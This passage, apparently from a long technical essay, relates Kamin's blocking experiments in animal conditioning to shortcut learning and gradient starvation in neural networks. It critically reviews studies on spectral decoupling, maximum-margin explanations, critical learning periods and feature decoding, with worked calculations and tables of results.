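So far A has predicted the label perfectly, as Kamin's noise predicted the shock, but shortcuts in real data usually have exceptions. Suppose A agrees with the label in 95% of examples and B agrees with it in all of them. Labels and features are again coded as +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error.

In phase one the best the network can do with A alone is w_A = 0.9, because A is right in 95% of examples and wrong in 5%. In phase two the weights change at these average rates:

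- w_A changes at the rate 0.9 − w_A − 0.9w_B
- w_B changes at the rate 1 − 0.9w_A − w_B

Both rates are zero only when w_A = 0 and w_B = 1, so the network eventually stops using A entirely. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that the sum of the weights approaches 1 quickly, at a rate of 1.9, while the difference w_B − w_A approaches 1 slowly, at a rate of 0.1. Once the sum is close to 1, w_B is 1 − 0.95e^(−0.1t) in the pretrained network and 1 − 0.5e^(−0.1t) in the control.

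| Time in phase two | w_B, A pretrained | w_B, control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |

An imperfect blocking feature delays learning about B but doesn't prevent it. The slow rate, 0.1, is twice the share of exceptions. If A were wrong in 1% of examples instead of 5%, the shift from A to B would take five times as long, and if A were never wrong, the shift would not happen. The share of exceptions therefore matters much more than the head start. With 5% exceptions, w_B reaches 0.99 at t = 39 in the control and at t = 46 in the pretrained network, less than a fifth later. With 1% exceptions, even the control takes until t = 196.

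With cross-entropy, a single exception changes the solution that training converges toward. The maximum-margin weights must then satisfy both w_B + w_A ≥ 1 and w_B − w_A ≥ 1, and the smallest-norm solution is w_A = 0 and w_B = 1. Soudry's theorem again does not imply that the network will approach this solution quickly.

Kamin's rats learned about the light more slowly than we would expect from this model. They still showed no fear of it after 16 alternating trials had made the noise unreliable. If attention also contributes to blocking, it could prevent a rat from learning about the light where the delta rule would only slow that learning.

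An experiment with trained networks is consistent with the calculation. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks could classify images by a simple low-level pattern or by a symbol. When both were equally reliable, the networks favoured the pattern. When some images carried a misleading pattern, the networks also used the symbol. Symbols took far more passes through the data to learn than patterns, so the networks probably learned the pattern first. The experimenters did not set this order, however, because they trained the networks on both cues together.

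### Blocking inside trained attention layers

The analysis above is algebra about a network with two weights, but Qiao also looked for blocking in trained models that use linear attention. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses attention layers to let each item in a sequence draw on earlier items. In linear attention, the layer does this with a small memory, a grid of numbers that it updates after each item. Some versions add each new association to the memory. Another version, DeltaNet, uses the delta rule, computing what the memory already predicts and writing only the error.

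This memory lasts for one input sequence. Qiao could therefore run a blocking experiment within a single input, with cue A and its outcome repeated several times, then A and B together with the same outcome, then B alone. The network's weights did not change during the experiment. The models were small, with one or two layers. Their training consisted only of recalling random sets of 4 to 16 cue–outcome pairs and included no blocking sequences.

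In the one-layer models, the blocking index was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for attention that stores co-occurrences. The difference is clear, but 0.084 is far below the 0.94 that the delta rule alone gave in simulation. Part of that gap arises because Qiao compared the directions of the model's output and the outcome, so a weak association in the right direction scores as well as a strong one.

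So Qiao added a second test. He paired B with another cue, G, which the model had separately learned to associate with a different outcome. If B is blocked, the response to the pair should be close to G's outcome; otherwise it should be a mixture of the two outcomes. The effect was 0.103 for DeltaNet and 0.017 for the co-occurrence version. Two other versions without an error term scored 0.040 each, so DeltaNet still ranked first, but by a smaller margin. In two-layer models, DeltaNet scored 0.109 on the second test and the co-occurrence version scored 0.021, but one run out of three produced most of DeltaNet's average on the first measure. Qiao relies on the order of the results rather than their size, which seems right.

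Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which has no exact counterpart among the learning rules Qiao compares. Softmax attention scored 0.014 on the second test, about the same as no blocking. These results therefore give no reason to expect blocking within the context of a standard language model.

Qiao also reports overshadowing, but that result is less informative. When one cue in a compound was three times as salient as the other, the response to it was about three times as strong under every memory rule, including those with no error term. This comparison between the two cues doesn't show that less was learned about the weaker cue than if it had been trained alone. Under a rule that only stores co-occurrences, the amount learned would have been exactly the same.

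Qiao built a model that bears on the dispute between attention and error in animals, a version of DeltaNet in which each cue has its own learning rate. The rate can rise or fall with how surprising the cue's past outcomes were, an idea from a theory that the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980. The mechanism worked when Qiao set it by hand, but it played little part in the trained models. On a task that mixed stable with changeable cues, the new model scored 0.755 and plain DeltaNet 0.759. In some trained models the mechanism had a slight opposite sign, so that they learned more slowly about cues whose past outcomes were more surprising, as Mackintosh's theory predicts. Qiao treats that as a hypothesis to test. At most, the work suggests that a network can do well on such tasks without anything like an animal's changing attention.

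Qiao states that the match with conditioning covers associations formed within the context, not the slow training that sets the network's weights. Gradient starvation happens during that training, so a DeltaNet model that shows blocking in its memory could still learn two image features in either order without one blocking the other, and the reverse is equally possible.

The same reservation applies to networks that researchers design as models of the brain. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, report that a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, reproduces blocking and overshadowing along with many other conditioning effects. Each neuron learns from the gap between its actual firing and the firing predicted from its other inputs, and a separate surprise signal reduces learning when the network predicts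 the outcome. We would expect blocking in a network with these two mechanisms built in. The result shows that the theory can work in a more realistic circuit, but we can't infer from it what happens in a classifier that nobody designed to behave like an animal.

### Order matters even without a shared error

A network with hidden layers must build its features before it can weight them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) directly tests whether a feature learned first takes up more of the hidden layers.

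The researchers' simplest network had four layers and received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. They trained it to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, it output both correctly on every new example. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one.

The gap might have come from the order of learning, since the network also learned the easy feature first. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first changed little, because networks learn it first anyway. *Representation biases* (2025), which revisits these experiments, also concludes that order explains only part of the difference.

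Some of the remaining gap came from how Lampinen and colleagues measured the hard feature. A network can compute whether four inputs have an odd sum in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, and a measure of only the final answer misses those steps. When they counted all activity related to the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first but stayed large in networks trained on both features together.

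This experiment can't test blocking, although it resembles a two-phase experiment, because the two features were statistically independent and the network had a separate output for each, with its own error. Learning the easy feature therefore did not reduce the error on the hard one, and the network eventually learned both perfectly. The results show that a feature learned second can end up with a weaker representation even when learning the first has not reduced its error, so a weak representation in a real two-phase experiment would not by itself show that the first feature had starved the second.

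A network can rely completely on a weak representation of a hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction that carried the hard feature and found that this flipped only the network's answer about that feature. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the easy feature.

### Depriving half of the input

Work on critical periods, the early stages of life in which a temporary loss of sensation does permanent harm, comes closer to Kamin's design. For example, a kitten that grows up with one eye covered may never see properly with it. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers.

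The two halves of each image went through separate early layers, whose outputs then merged. For a varying number of passes through the data, one half was blurred and the other clear. The network then trained for another 180 passes with both halves clear. This lets the experimenter control which half the network learns first. Both halves carry the same kind of information, so neither is harder to learn than the other.

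After a long enough period of blur, the units in the last hidden layer responded almost only to the half that had been clear from the start. Accuracy on new images also fell, and it fell further in deeper networks. Later training with all the information available did not repair the damage. The neglected source seems to be largely missing from the representation, so retraining the last layer could not recover it.

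It is unclear whether this result should be called blocking. Kleinman and colleagues think that features inhibit each other because they compete to solve the task, an explanation close to gradient starvation. But the layers that processed the blurred half were also learning in phase one, and they may have settled into a state that suited blurred images and was hard to leave. The two halves of a picture are also not redundant in the way that Kamin's noise and light were, since each shows parts of the object that the other lacks.

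A simpler model by the same researchers removes the first of these problems. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto used networks in which every layer only multiplies and adds, so they could describe the learning with equations. Two pathways received the same input, and the network's output was the sum of theirs. For a while, the researchers held the weights of one pathway, B, fixed while the other, A, kept learning. B could not have learned anything wrong in that time, because its weights did not change.

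Holding pathway B back at the very start of training led pathway A to learn every feature and B to learn none, even though B was free to change for most of the run. Holding B back late in training, after both pathways had learned, made no difference. When the restriction began between these two points, B missed only the features that neither pathway had learned by then. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers.

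A small calculation shows why depth strengthens blocking. In a pathway with two layers, a feature's strength is the product of two weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the error times the other weight. If the two weights are equal, the strength grows in proportion to both the error and its own current value. Suppose A has reached 0.9 out of a target of 1 when B, at 0.001, starts to learn. In a one-layer network, A and B would grow by equal amounts until the error was gone, and B would reach 0.05. With two layers, both grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays fixed and B stops at 0.0011. In a control where both start at 0.001, each reaches 0.5 in either network. The blocking index is therefore 0.90 with one layer and 0.998 with two. With more than two layers, the stronger pathway grows by the larger percentage, so B falls further behind.

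Kleinman and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether a missing error causes the weak learning. They again held B back at the start, but this time they permanently disabled one feature in pathway A. Once they released B, it learned only that feature, the one for which A could not remove the error. The result mirrors an experiment on animals in which the neuroscientist R. W. Guillery damaged a small area of the open eye's retina and found that the covered eye recovered the matching part of its vision. Of all the network experiments on learning order, the disabled-feature experiment gives the best evidence that a missing error causes the weak learning, although its network lacked the nonlinear steps that real classifiers depend on.

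A network can sometimes recover from a bad start. In other simulations, the same researchers trained a three-layer linear network to fill in the missing entries of a grid of 10,000 numbers, first for one grid and then for a simpler one. Long training on the first grid worsened the network's guesses about the second when 2,000 entries were visible, but had no lasting effect when 3,000 or 4,000 were. The extra entries worked much like exceptions to a shortcut, because they produced errors that the old solution could not remove.

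### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a strict version of Kamin's two-phase experiment in a deep classifier, with the second feature added only after training on the first has lowered the loss, though several studies come close.

*On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) isolates the effect of the shared error particularly well. Each image held two handwritten digits side by side, and the network learned to predict the label of the left one. A second classifier then predicted the right digit from the frozen features. The more the left digit revealed about the label, the worse the features for the right digit were. The two digits went through separate networks, so they could not compete for hidden units and could affect each other only through the error at the output. But the network was trained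 on both digits from the beginning, so this is a case of overshadowing rather than blocking.

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, trained networks in ten phases. The task was to separate photographs of vehicles and horses from photographs of other animals, and every training image also contained a small square whose colour indicated the correct class. The colours changed from one phase to the next. The methods he compared averaged below 70% accuracy on images without squares, while a network trained without squares reached 96.73%. Each change of colour should have raised the error again and allowed the network to learn from the objects, and some networks did find a good solution along the way. They soon lost it because every phase supplied a new shortcut. The objects were also present from the first image, so Lesort never introduced a new target feature to a network that had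 already learned to solve the task with another.

The coloured squares did much less harm when the network had already learned to classify other photographs. This could be a sort of blocking in reverse, in which the network learns useful features before it encounters the shortcut. It could equally be that such a network has learned to ignore small coloured patches, which is Lesort's explanation.

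The missing experiment would not be difficult to run, but the control would need more care. With the bird pictures, phase one could use landscapes without birds, and phase two could add a bird that always matched the background. A network starting from random weights would have a larger error than the pretrained one, but its hidden units would also not yet be committed to any feature. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the early passes through the data determine how well many training methods work, including those that combine several sources of information. If the pretrained network learned little about birds, it might have been past the stage at which it learns new features easily. A better control would train on an unrelated feature in phase one, like Qiao's cue C, for as long and to as low a loss. Its hidden units would be just as committed when the birds appeared, but the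 error would be large because the background would not yet predict anything.

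## Gradient starvation: brightened dogs and coloured digits

The experiments that gave gradient starvation its name present every feature from the first step, without imposing an order of learning. The network learns one feature sooner because that feature is more common or stronger than the rest. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) while studying a common feature alongside a rare one.

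### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose every picture of a waterbird shows water, a fraction λ of those pictures also show webbed feet, and pictures of landbirds show neither. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.) Either feature is then enough to identify a waterbird with certainty.

The network has one hidden layer. Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume that each hidden unit starts out responding to only one of the two classes, and they prove that this stays true during training if the classes are different enough. One unit is then enough to follow what the network learns about waterbirds. Call its response to water a, its response to webbed feet b, and its weight on the output z. The logit is za for a picture with water alone and z(a + b) for a picture with both features. The two responses grow at these rates:

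- a: λz/(1 + e^(z(a+b))) + (1 − λ)z/(1 + e^(za))
- b: λz/(1 + e^(z(a+b)))

In each term, 1/(1 + e^logit) is the prediction error. The terms with λ come from pictures that show webbed feet, which train both responses. The term with 1 − λ comes from the other pictures, which train only the response to water. b has only one term, and the error in it shrinks as a grows.

An upper limit on b follows from these rates. The error is smaller for pictures with both features than for pictures with water alone, so a grows at least 1/λ times as fast as b. If a also starts at least 1/λ times as large, b can never exceed λa. Now let training stop when water alone gives the correct label a probability of 99.99%, which takes a logit of 9.21. With λ = 0.1, webbed feet alone then give a logit of at most 0.92, or a probability of at most 72%. The limit for other cases is as follows:

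| Share of waterbird pictures with webbed feet | Limit when water alone gives 99% | Limit when water alone gives 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A rare feature gets fewer updates, so it would lag behind even without starvation. A calculation with z held at 1, a and b starting at zero, and λ set to 0.1 separates the two effects. If webbed feet had an error of their own, unaffected by the water, they would reach 99.9% by the time water reached 99.99%. With the shared error, they reach only about 66% in that time. Nearly all of the shortfall here therefore comes from the loss of error rather than from rarity.

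Since b is positive, webbed feet alone always give "waterbird" a probability above 50%, so the network answers correctly, but with a low confidence that resembles the weak fear of Kamin's rats. The paper overstates this result when it describes the network as unable to classify the rare feature.

The equivalent in Kamin's experiments would be to pair the noise with a shock on every trial and add the light on one trial in ten. This mixes blocking, because the noise is mostly trained alone, with overshadowing, because some trials with both cues come early.

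### Brightened dogs and darkened cats

To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a public collection. They then trained a standard deep network to tell dogs from cats. The network scored 100% on test pictures altered the same way and 43.2% on untouched ones.

They concluded that the network classified by brightness alone and that features such as whiskers and the shape of the animal "were not learnt". The evidence for heavy reliance on brightness is good, since a network that gave much weight to the animal itself should do better than 43.2%. (Guessing would give about 50% if the test set had equal numbers of dogs and cats. A slightly lower score could arise if the dogs in ordinary photographs happen to be a little darker than the cats.)

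The network may still have learned other features, such as shape. Even an unaltered photograph has some brightness, which the network can use to classify it. That brightness could have outweighed what the network learned about shape, just as a water background can outweigh the features of a landbird. Measuring decoding accuracy would have helped to show whether the hidden layers carried information about the animals.

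The experiment also does not show how much frequency mattered. Brightness was present in every picture and whiskers were visible in only some, but brightness also affected every pixel and was very easy to learn. The network might therefore have relied on brightness even if whiskers had been visible in every photograph.

A related experiment shows why it helps to vary the two features separately. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used photographs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. These were their network's answers on a test set in which colour no longer predicted the animal:

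| Animal | Share labelled "dog" |
|---|---|
| Bright dogs | 94% |
| Dark dogs | 94% |
| Bright cats | 77% |
| Dark cats | 9% |

The network got most of the bright cats wrong, so it relied on colour. But it also separated dark dogs from dark cats very well, which colour could not have helped it do, so it had clearly learned something else about the animals. This network had advantages over the earlier one, since its training data included exceptions to the colour rule and it had probably been pretrained on other photographs. Even so, accuracy on bright cats alone would have given the same misleading impression as the 43.2%.

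### Strong features and weak ones

*Gradient Starvation* examines the strength of features rather than their frequency. It begins with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a small gap. The network learned an almost straight boundary that ignored the vertical position and passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimizer and other common adjustments did not help.

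This is fairly good evidence that the absence of error matters. The vertical position was almost as informative after the shift as before it, but the horizontal position could now classify every example alone. Before the shift, the horizontal position had left errors that the network could remove only by also using the vertical position.

The formal theory behind this example covers very wide networks. Each weight in such a network moves so little during training that the output is close to a linear function of the weights. A table can then describe the network, with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Each entry records how much a change in that weight would shift that example's logit towards the correct label. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into perpendicular directions, and the theory calls each direction a feature. A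 feature in this sense has three properties:

- Its strength, s, is larger if moving the weights in that direction has a larger effect on the outputs.
- Its amount in each example is positive where the feature favours the correct label and negative where it favours the wrong one.
- The network's response to it, r, is the sum of the logits in favour of the correct labels, with each example weighted by the amount of the feature it contains.

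Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. The paper's main theorem proves that this happens under restrictive conditions. It assumes two classes and two features, with feature 1 the stronger and a slight overlap between the features in the examples. It also assumes that training minimises cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. The proof relies on approximations that hold when the overlap is small.

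The researchers illustrate the result with only two examples. The first contains 0.8 of feature 1 and −0.6 of feature 2, and the second contains 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight decay of 1, raising feature 1's strength from 2 to 6 raises the response to it from 1.46 to 3.62. The response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16, even though its strength stays at 2.

This resembles overshadowing more than blocking. The network trains on both features together, and the definition concerns how the response to one changes when the other is stronger, much as an experimenter might compare a loud noise with a faint one. The definition also covers only the end of training. A linearised network with weight decay has a single best set of weights, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Training on feature 1 alone beforehand would therefore not change the final response to feature 2, whereas blocking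 in Kamin's experiment depended on the earlier training.

The definition also can't represent Kamin's noise and light as separate features. In the compound phase they always came together and a shock always followed, so in the theory's terms both would have positive amounts in every example. But the decomposition makes the amounts of different features perpendicular, and two lists of positive numbers never are, so it would merge noise and light into a single feature. The same requirement is why feature 2 favours the wrong label in one of the two examples above. The theorem describes competition between a feature that is always right and a weaker one that is sometimes wrong, which is a narrower case than the word "starvation" suggests.

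### A penalty on large logits

If a network starves other features by becoming very confident in one, limiting its confidence might help. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a method called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the logit. For a single example, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2)m²

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and m is the example's margin, the logit with its sign chosen so that it is positive when it favours the correct label.

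Cross-entropy alone always decreases as m grows, but with the penalty, the total loss is lowest at a finite m. If c is 0.1, this value is 1.63, which gives the correct label a probability of 84%. At that point, cross-entropy still pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.16, but the penalty pushes it down equally hard.

When the shortcut classifies a picture with too little confidence, the network could raise the weight on the shortcut, but that would push its outputs for other pictures past 1.63 and increase their penalty. Learning a new feature avoids this increase. The researchers show that, in the linearised network, the penalty removes the terms through which a strong feature affects the learning of a weak one.

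The penalty doesn't always preserve an error signal. If the shortcut gives every picture a margin of exactly 1.63, the two pushes cancel on every picture and leave no signal for learning a second feature. In the two-weight network of the previous section, where both cues were always right, the penalty would make blocking permanent, as squared error did. Spectral decoupling can help only if the shortcut works better for some examples than for others, which is usually true of real photographs.

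The penalty also works differently from unblocking in Kamin's rats, where a stronger shock raised the outcome above what the noise predicted. The penalty instead lowers the level at which learning stops.

### Coloured digits

The best-known test of spectral decoupling uses Coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in red or green. The network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The experimenters assign a wrong label to 25% of the digits, so a perfect reading of the shapes gives only 75% accuracy. They colour the digits so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. In the test data, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

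| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization favours features that predict the label equally well in both halves of the training data, so it requires a record of which half each image came from. Spectral decoupling did slightly better without that information.

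The researchers tested the trained networks on four variants of the test images. Grey digits are a target-alone test of shape. Coloured digits are a conflict test, because the colours now mostly indicate the wrong label. Coloured images without digits test the shortcut alone, and blank grey images contain no information.

On coloured images without digits, the networks trained with cross-entropy and with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule, which was now almost always wrong. With the digits restored, the cross-entropy network scored 23.9% and the spectral decoupling network 67.2%. According to the researchers, both networks used colour, but the spectral decoupling penalty made predictions from colour less confident, so shape could outweigh colour. The cross-entropy network's predictions from colour alone were almost completely confident.

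The cross-entropy network had apparently learned something about shape too, since adding the digits raised its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The conflict test therefore shows that shape had too little influence to overcome colour, not that colour had prevented the network from learning shape.

A more basic problem with treating this as starvation is that colour was the better predictor during training, agreeing with the label in 85% of images while shape agreed in only 75%. The probability that colour is right and shape wrong is therefore 0.85 × 0.25, or 0.2125, compared with 0.15 × 0.75, or 0.1125, for the reverse. A classifier that was ideal for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score 10% on the test data. The ordinary network did better than that, at 23.7%. Spectral decoupling did well because it gave shape more influence than the training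 data justified, which helped only because the test reversed the colours.

Colour did far less harm than one would expect from the 23.7% when Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer network on clean labels. In their version, colour agreed with the label in 95% of images, and there was no label noise to make shape less reliable. On a test set with colours balanced between the classes, the network scored about 92% with or without the penalty. If it classified all the digits with the usual colour correctly, it must have got about 84% of the others right too. Colour still did some harm, since a network trained on ordinary digits scored above 98%.

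The researchers in the original experiment used accuracy in the test environment to choose settings, such as the strength of the penalty, for every method they compared. A web page accompanying *Gradient Starvation* describes this practice as "indeed cheating" and says the results should serve only as a probe of what the networks rely on.

One of those tuned settings, the delay before the penalty took effect, makes the experiment more interesting as a comparison with unblocking. The penalty began only after 450 training steps, by which time the ordinary network had started to overfit. The network had presumably already learned the colour rule, yet changing the loss still made it use shape in its answers. This comes close to changing the error while leaving the features alone. A fair comparison would need a target-alone or decoding test just before the change and again afterwards, because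 the penalty might have increased the influence of existing knowledge of shape without adding to it.

### Blond men in CelebA

The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Most blond people in the collection are women, and blond men make up 0.85% of the 162,000 training pictures. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 40.4%. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

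This version of the method pulled the logits towards a different target for each of the two classes, with a different penalty strength for each, rather than pulling every logit towards zero as described above. The researchers tuned these four numbers for the best worst-group performance. The targets were 0.44 for dark hair, the common class, and 2.5 for blond hair, the rare class. These targets may have improved accuracy on blond men partly by making the network more likely to answer "blond" in general.

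The comparison with ordinary training was also less fair than it looks. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training as well as the settings of the other methods. This alone could move its worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They also tested Waterbirds, the bird pictures described earlier, and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs:

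| Training method and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, tuned on the worst group | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned on the worst group | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, tuned without group information | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group information | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Spectral decoupling helped on all three datasets, even when the researchers had no information about the groups. But its lead on CelebA was 9 points, compared with 43 in the original experiment. Two runs are also very few, particularly since the CelebA result for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

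Lim and colleagues had less success with spectral decoupling. They took pretrained networks and trained them further with cross-entropy, spectral decoupling or squared error, keeping the penalty strength at 0.1. Overall test accuracy was about 82% on Waterbirds and 95% on CelebA with all three losses. The predictions matched a "shortcut label" slightly better than the true one. On Waterbirds, this label counts a waterbird as one only if it appears against water. The comparison is a little circular, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the networks predicted. Still, the method doesn't seem to remove shortcuts reliably without careful tuning.

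### Large margins as a rival explanation

Puli and colleagues think the main cause of shortcut learning is the kind of solution that cross-entropy leads to in the long run, rather than a lack of error during training. They argue that the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, can rely more on a shortcut than on a core feature, even when the core feature predicts every label perfectly.

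They demonstrated this with artificial data. The shortcut was +10 or −10 and agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The core feature was +1 or −1 and always agreed with the label. Another 298 inputs contained only random noise. They trained a one-layer network on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the network classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%.

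The network did this by memorising the exceptions. A calculation with a single exception shows why that takes so little weight:

1. Using the core feature alone needs a weight of 1, so the squared length of the weight vector is 1.
2. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so a weight of only 0.15 contributes 1.5 to the margin of the ordinary examples. Its square is 0.0225.
3. The same weight contributes −1.5 to the exception, which therefore needs 2.5 from somewhere else. Its 298 noise values form a pattern that no other example shares, and small weights matched to that pattern can supply 2.5 at a squared length of about 0.02.
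4. The total is about 0.04, far below 1. The noise weights disturb the other examples only slightly, and the extra 0.5 in their margins covers that.

A single exception was enough to rule out the shortcut in the previous section's two-weight network, because the network had no noise inputs it could use to memorise the exception. A real image classifier has far more ways to memorise a picture. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut if there are few exceptions, the shortcut's values are large and there are enough noise inputs.

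The experiment alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The training loss had fallen to about one billionth, and such a small remaining error could also explain why the core feature gained so little weight. According to the theorem, even unlimited training would not have fixed the problem.

On this view, spectral decoupling works because it encourages equal margins. The core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas the shortcut raises most margins and lowers those of the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, if their artificial task has more examples than inputs, only the core feature can make all the margins equal. Three other losses they designed to discourage large margins also improved worst-group accuracy on the real datasets. They also found that the theory in *Gradient Starvation* assumes a structure that their artificial data lack, yet spectral decoupling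 still works on those data.

That criticism is fair, but it applies to a particular proof and does not rule out starvation. The two theories are also closer than they appear. In the linearised network of *Gradient Starvation*, the equations for spectral decoupling settle at the same value for every example, so all the margins end up equal. Both theories therefore predict that the penalty will help, and its success can't decide between them. Learning order might, because the maximum-margin solution is the same whichever feature the network learns first. Under starvation, the error left to drive learning of the second feature depends on what the network has already learned.

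### Shortcuts with the margin under control

Lim and colleagues argue that large margins are not the whole explanation either. They too start from a linearised network and split what it learns into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions. How fast the network learns each pattern depends on the pattern's eigenvalue, which corresponds to the square of the strength s above. In their model the examples form clusters, and most belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Patterns that match these large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

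The large clusters also keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, each cluster has its own direction and a centre at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples and v is the average variance within clusters, squared-error training gives its direction a weight of π/(v + π). With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore depends on the spread of the examples as well as the size of the clusters.

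They then considered a very strong penalty on the logits. Such a penalty keeps every margin small, and for small m the loss is approximately

ln 2 − m/2 + (c/2)m²

This is smallest at m = 1/(2c), and the loss rises with the square of the distance from that point. A strongly penalised cross-entropy loss is therefore almost the same as squared error with a small target. Squared error can favour shortcuts, so spectral decoupling can too, even though it controls the margins. In a small experiment with four clusters of points, a strong penalty moved a two-layer network's decision boundary to roughly where squared error had put it.

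This apparent contradiction of the proof that equal margins leave only the core feature comes from different assumptions about noise. In the artificial task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature is always +1 or −1, so it can fit every label exactly. In the model of Lim and colleagues, the examples vary around the centre of each cluster, and no weighted sum of the inputs fits them all exactly.

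The two-weight network shows how much this matters. Let the shortcut A agree with the label in 95% of examples, and let the core feature B equal the label plus random noise with variance v. The weights that minimise squared error are w_B = 0.19/(0.19 + v) and w_A = 0.9(1 − w_B):

| Noise variance in the core feature | Weight on the shortcut | Weight on the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
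| 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

Without noise, the network again ends up ignoring the shortcut. With a noise variance of 0.5, it relies mostly on the shortcut and would usually follow it in a conflict test. Yet these weights are the best possible for the training data, and the network reaches them from any starting point. The error is large enough for the network to learn B, but A provides information that a noisy B lacks.

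It is hard to say how noisy the core feature is in real photographs. A person can nearly always tell a waterbird from a landbird, but the noise depends on how cleanly the network's hidden layers separate them. Lim and colleagues found that in small convolutional networks trained on the bird pictures, the fastest-learned patterns depended mostly on the background, which supports their account of why networks learn shortcuts first. Their proof about the end of training covers only linear networks on idealised clusters. In their theory, a larger distance between clusters speeds up learning but reduces the final weight, so a feature that is learned early doesn't always have more influence at the end.

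## Colour, shape and parity: features that fade from the hidden layers

The brightened-dog experiment did not include a decoding test. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran such tests on networks trained with two useful features at once. In several cases the neglected feature had become harder to decode, sometimes harder than in an untrained network.

### Reading a feature from a frozen layer

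Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name the shape, colour or texture in a picture. Each picture showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, filled with one of ten textures. Training used seven of the ten values of each property.

The decoder was a single linear layer, trained to identify a property such as shape from the activity of one frozen layer. It can only compute weighted sums of that activity, so it can do little of the shape recognition itself. If it scores well, the frozen layer must already separate the shapes. Colour, shape and texture varied independently in the decoder's pictures, so it couldn't have identified shapes from their colour, as it could have if every triangle had been red.

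The baseline was an untrained network, since even random weights pass on much information. In an untrained AlexNet, colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer. Shape was less decodable and texture least, but both were well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options. Hermann and Lampinen called a feature enhanced if training raised its decoding accuracy and suppressed if training lowered it.

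When only one property determined the label, training enhanced that property (unless it was already at the ceiling) and partly suppressed the other two. This held for shape and texture as well as colour, so both networks could learn the harder properties when nothing easier predicted the label.

### Two features that always agree

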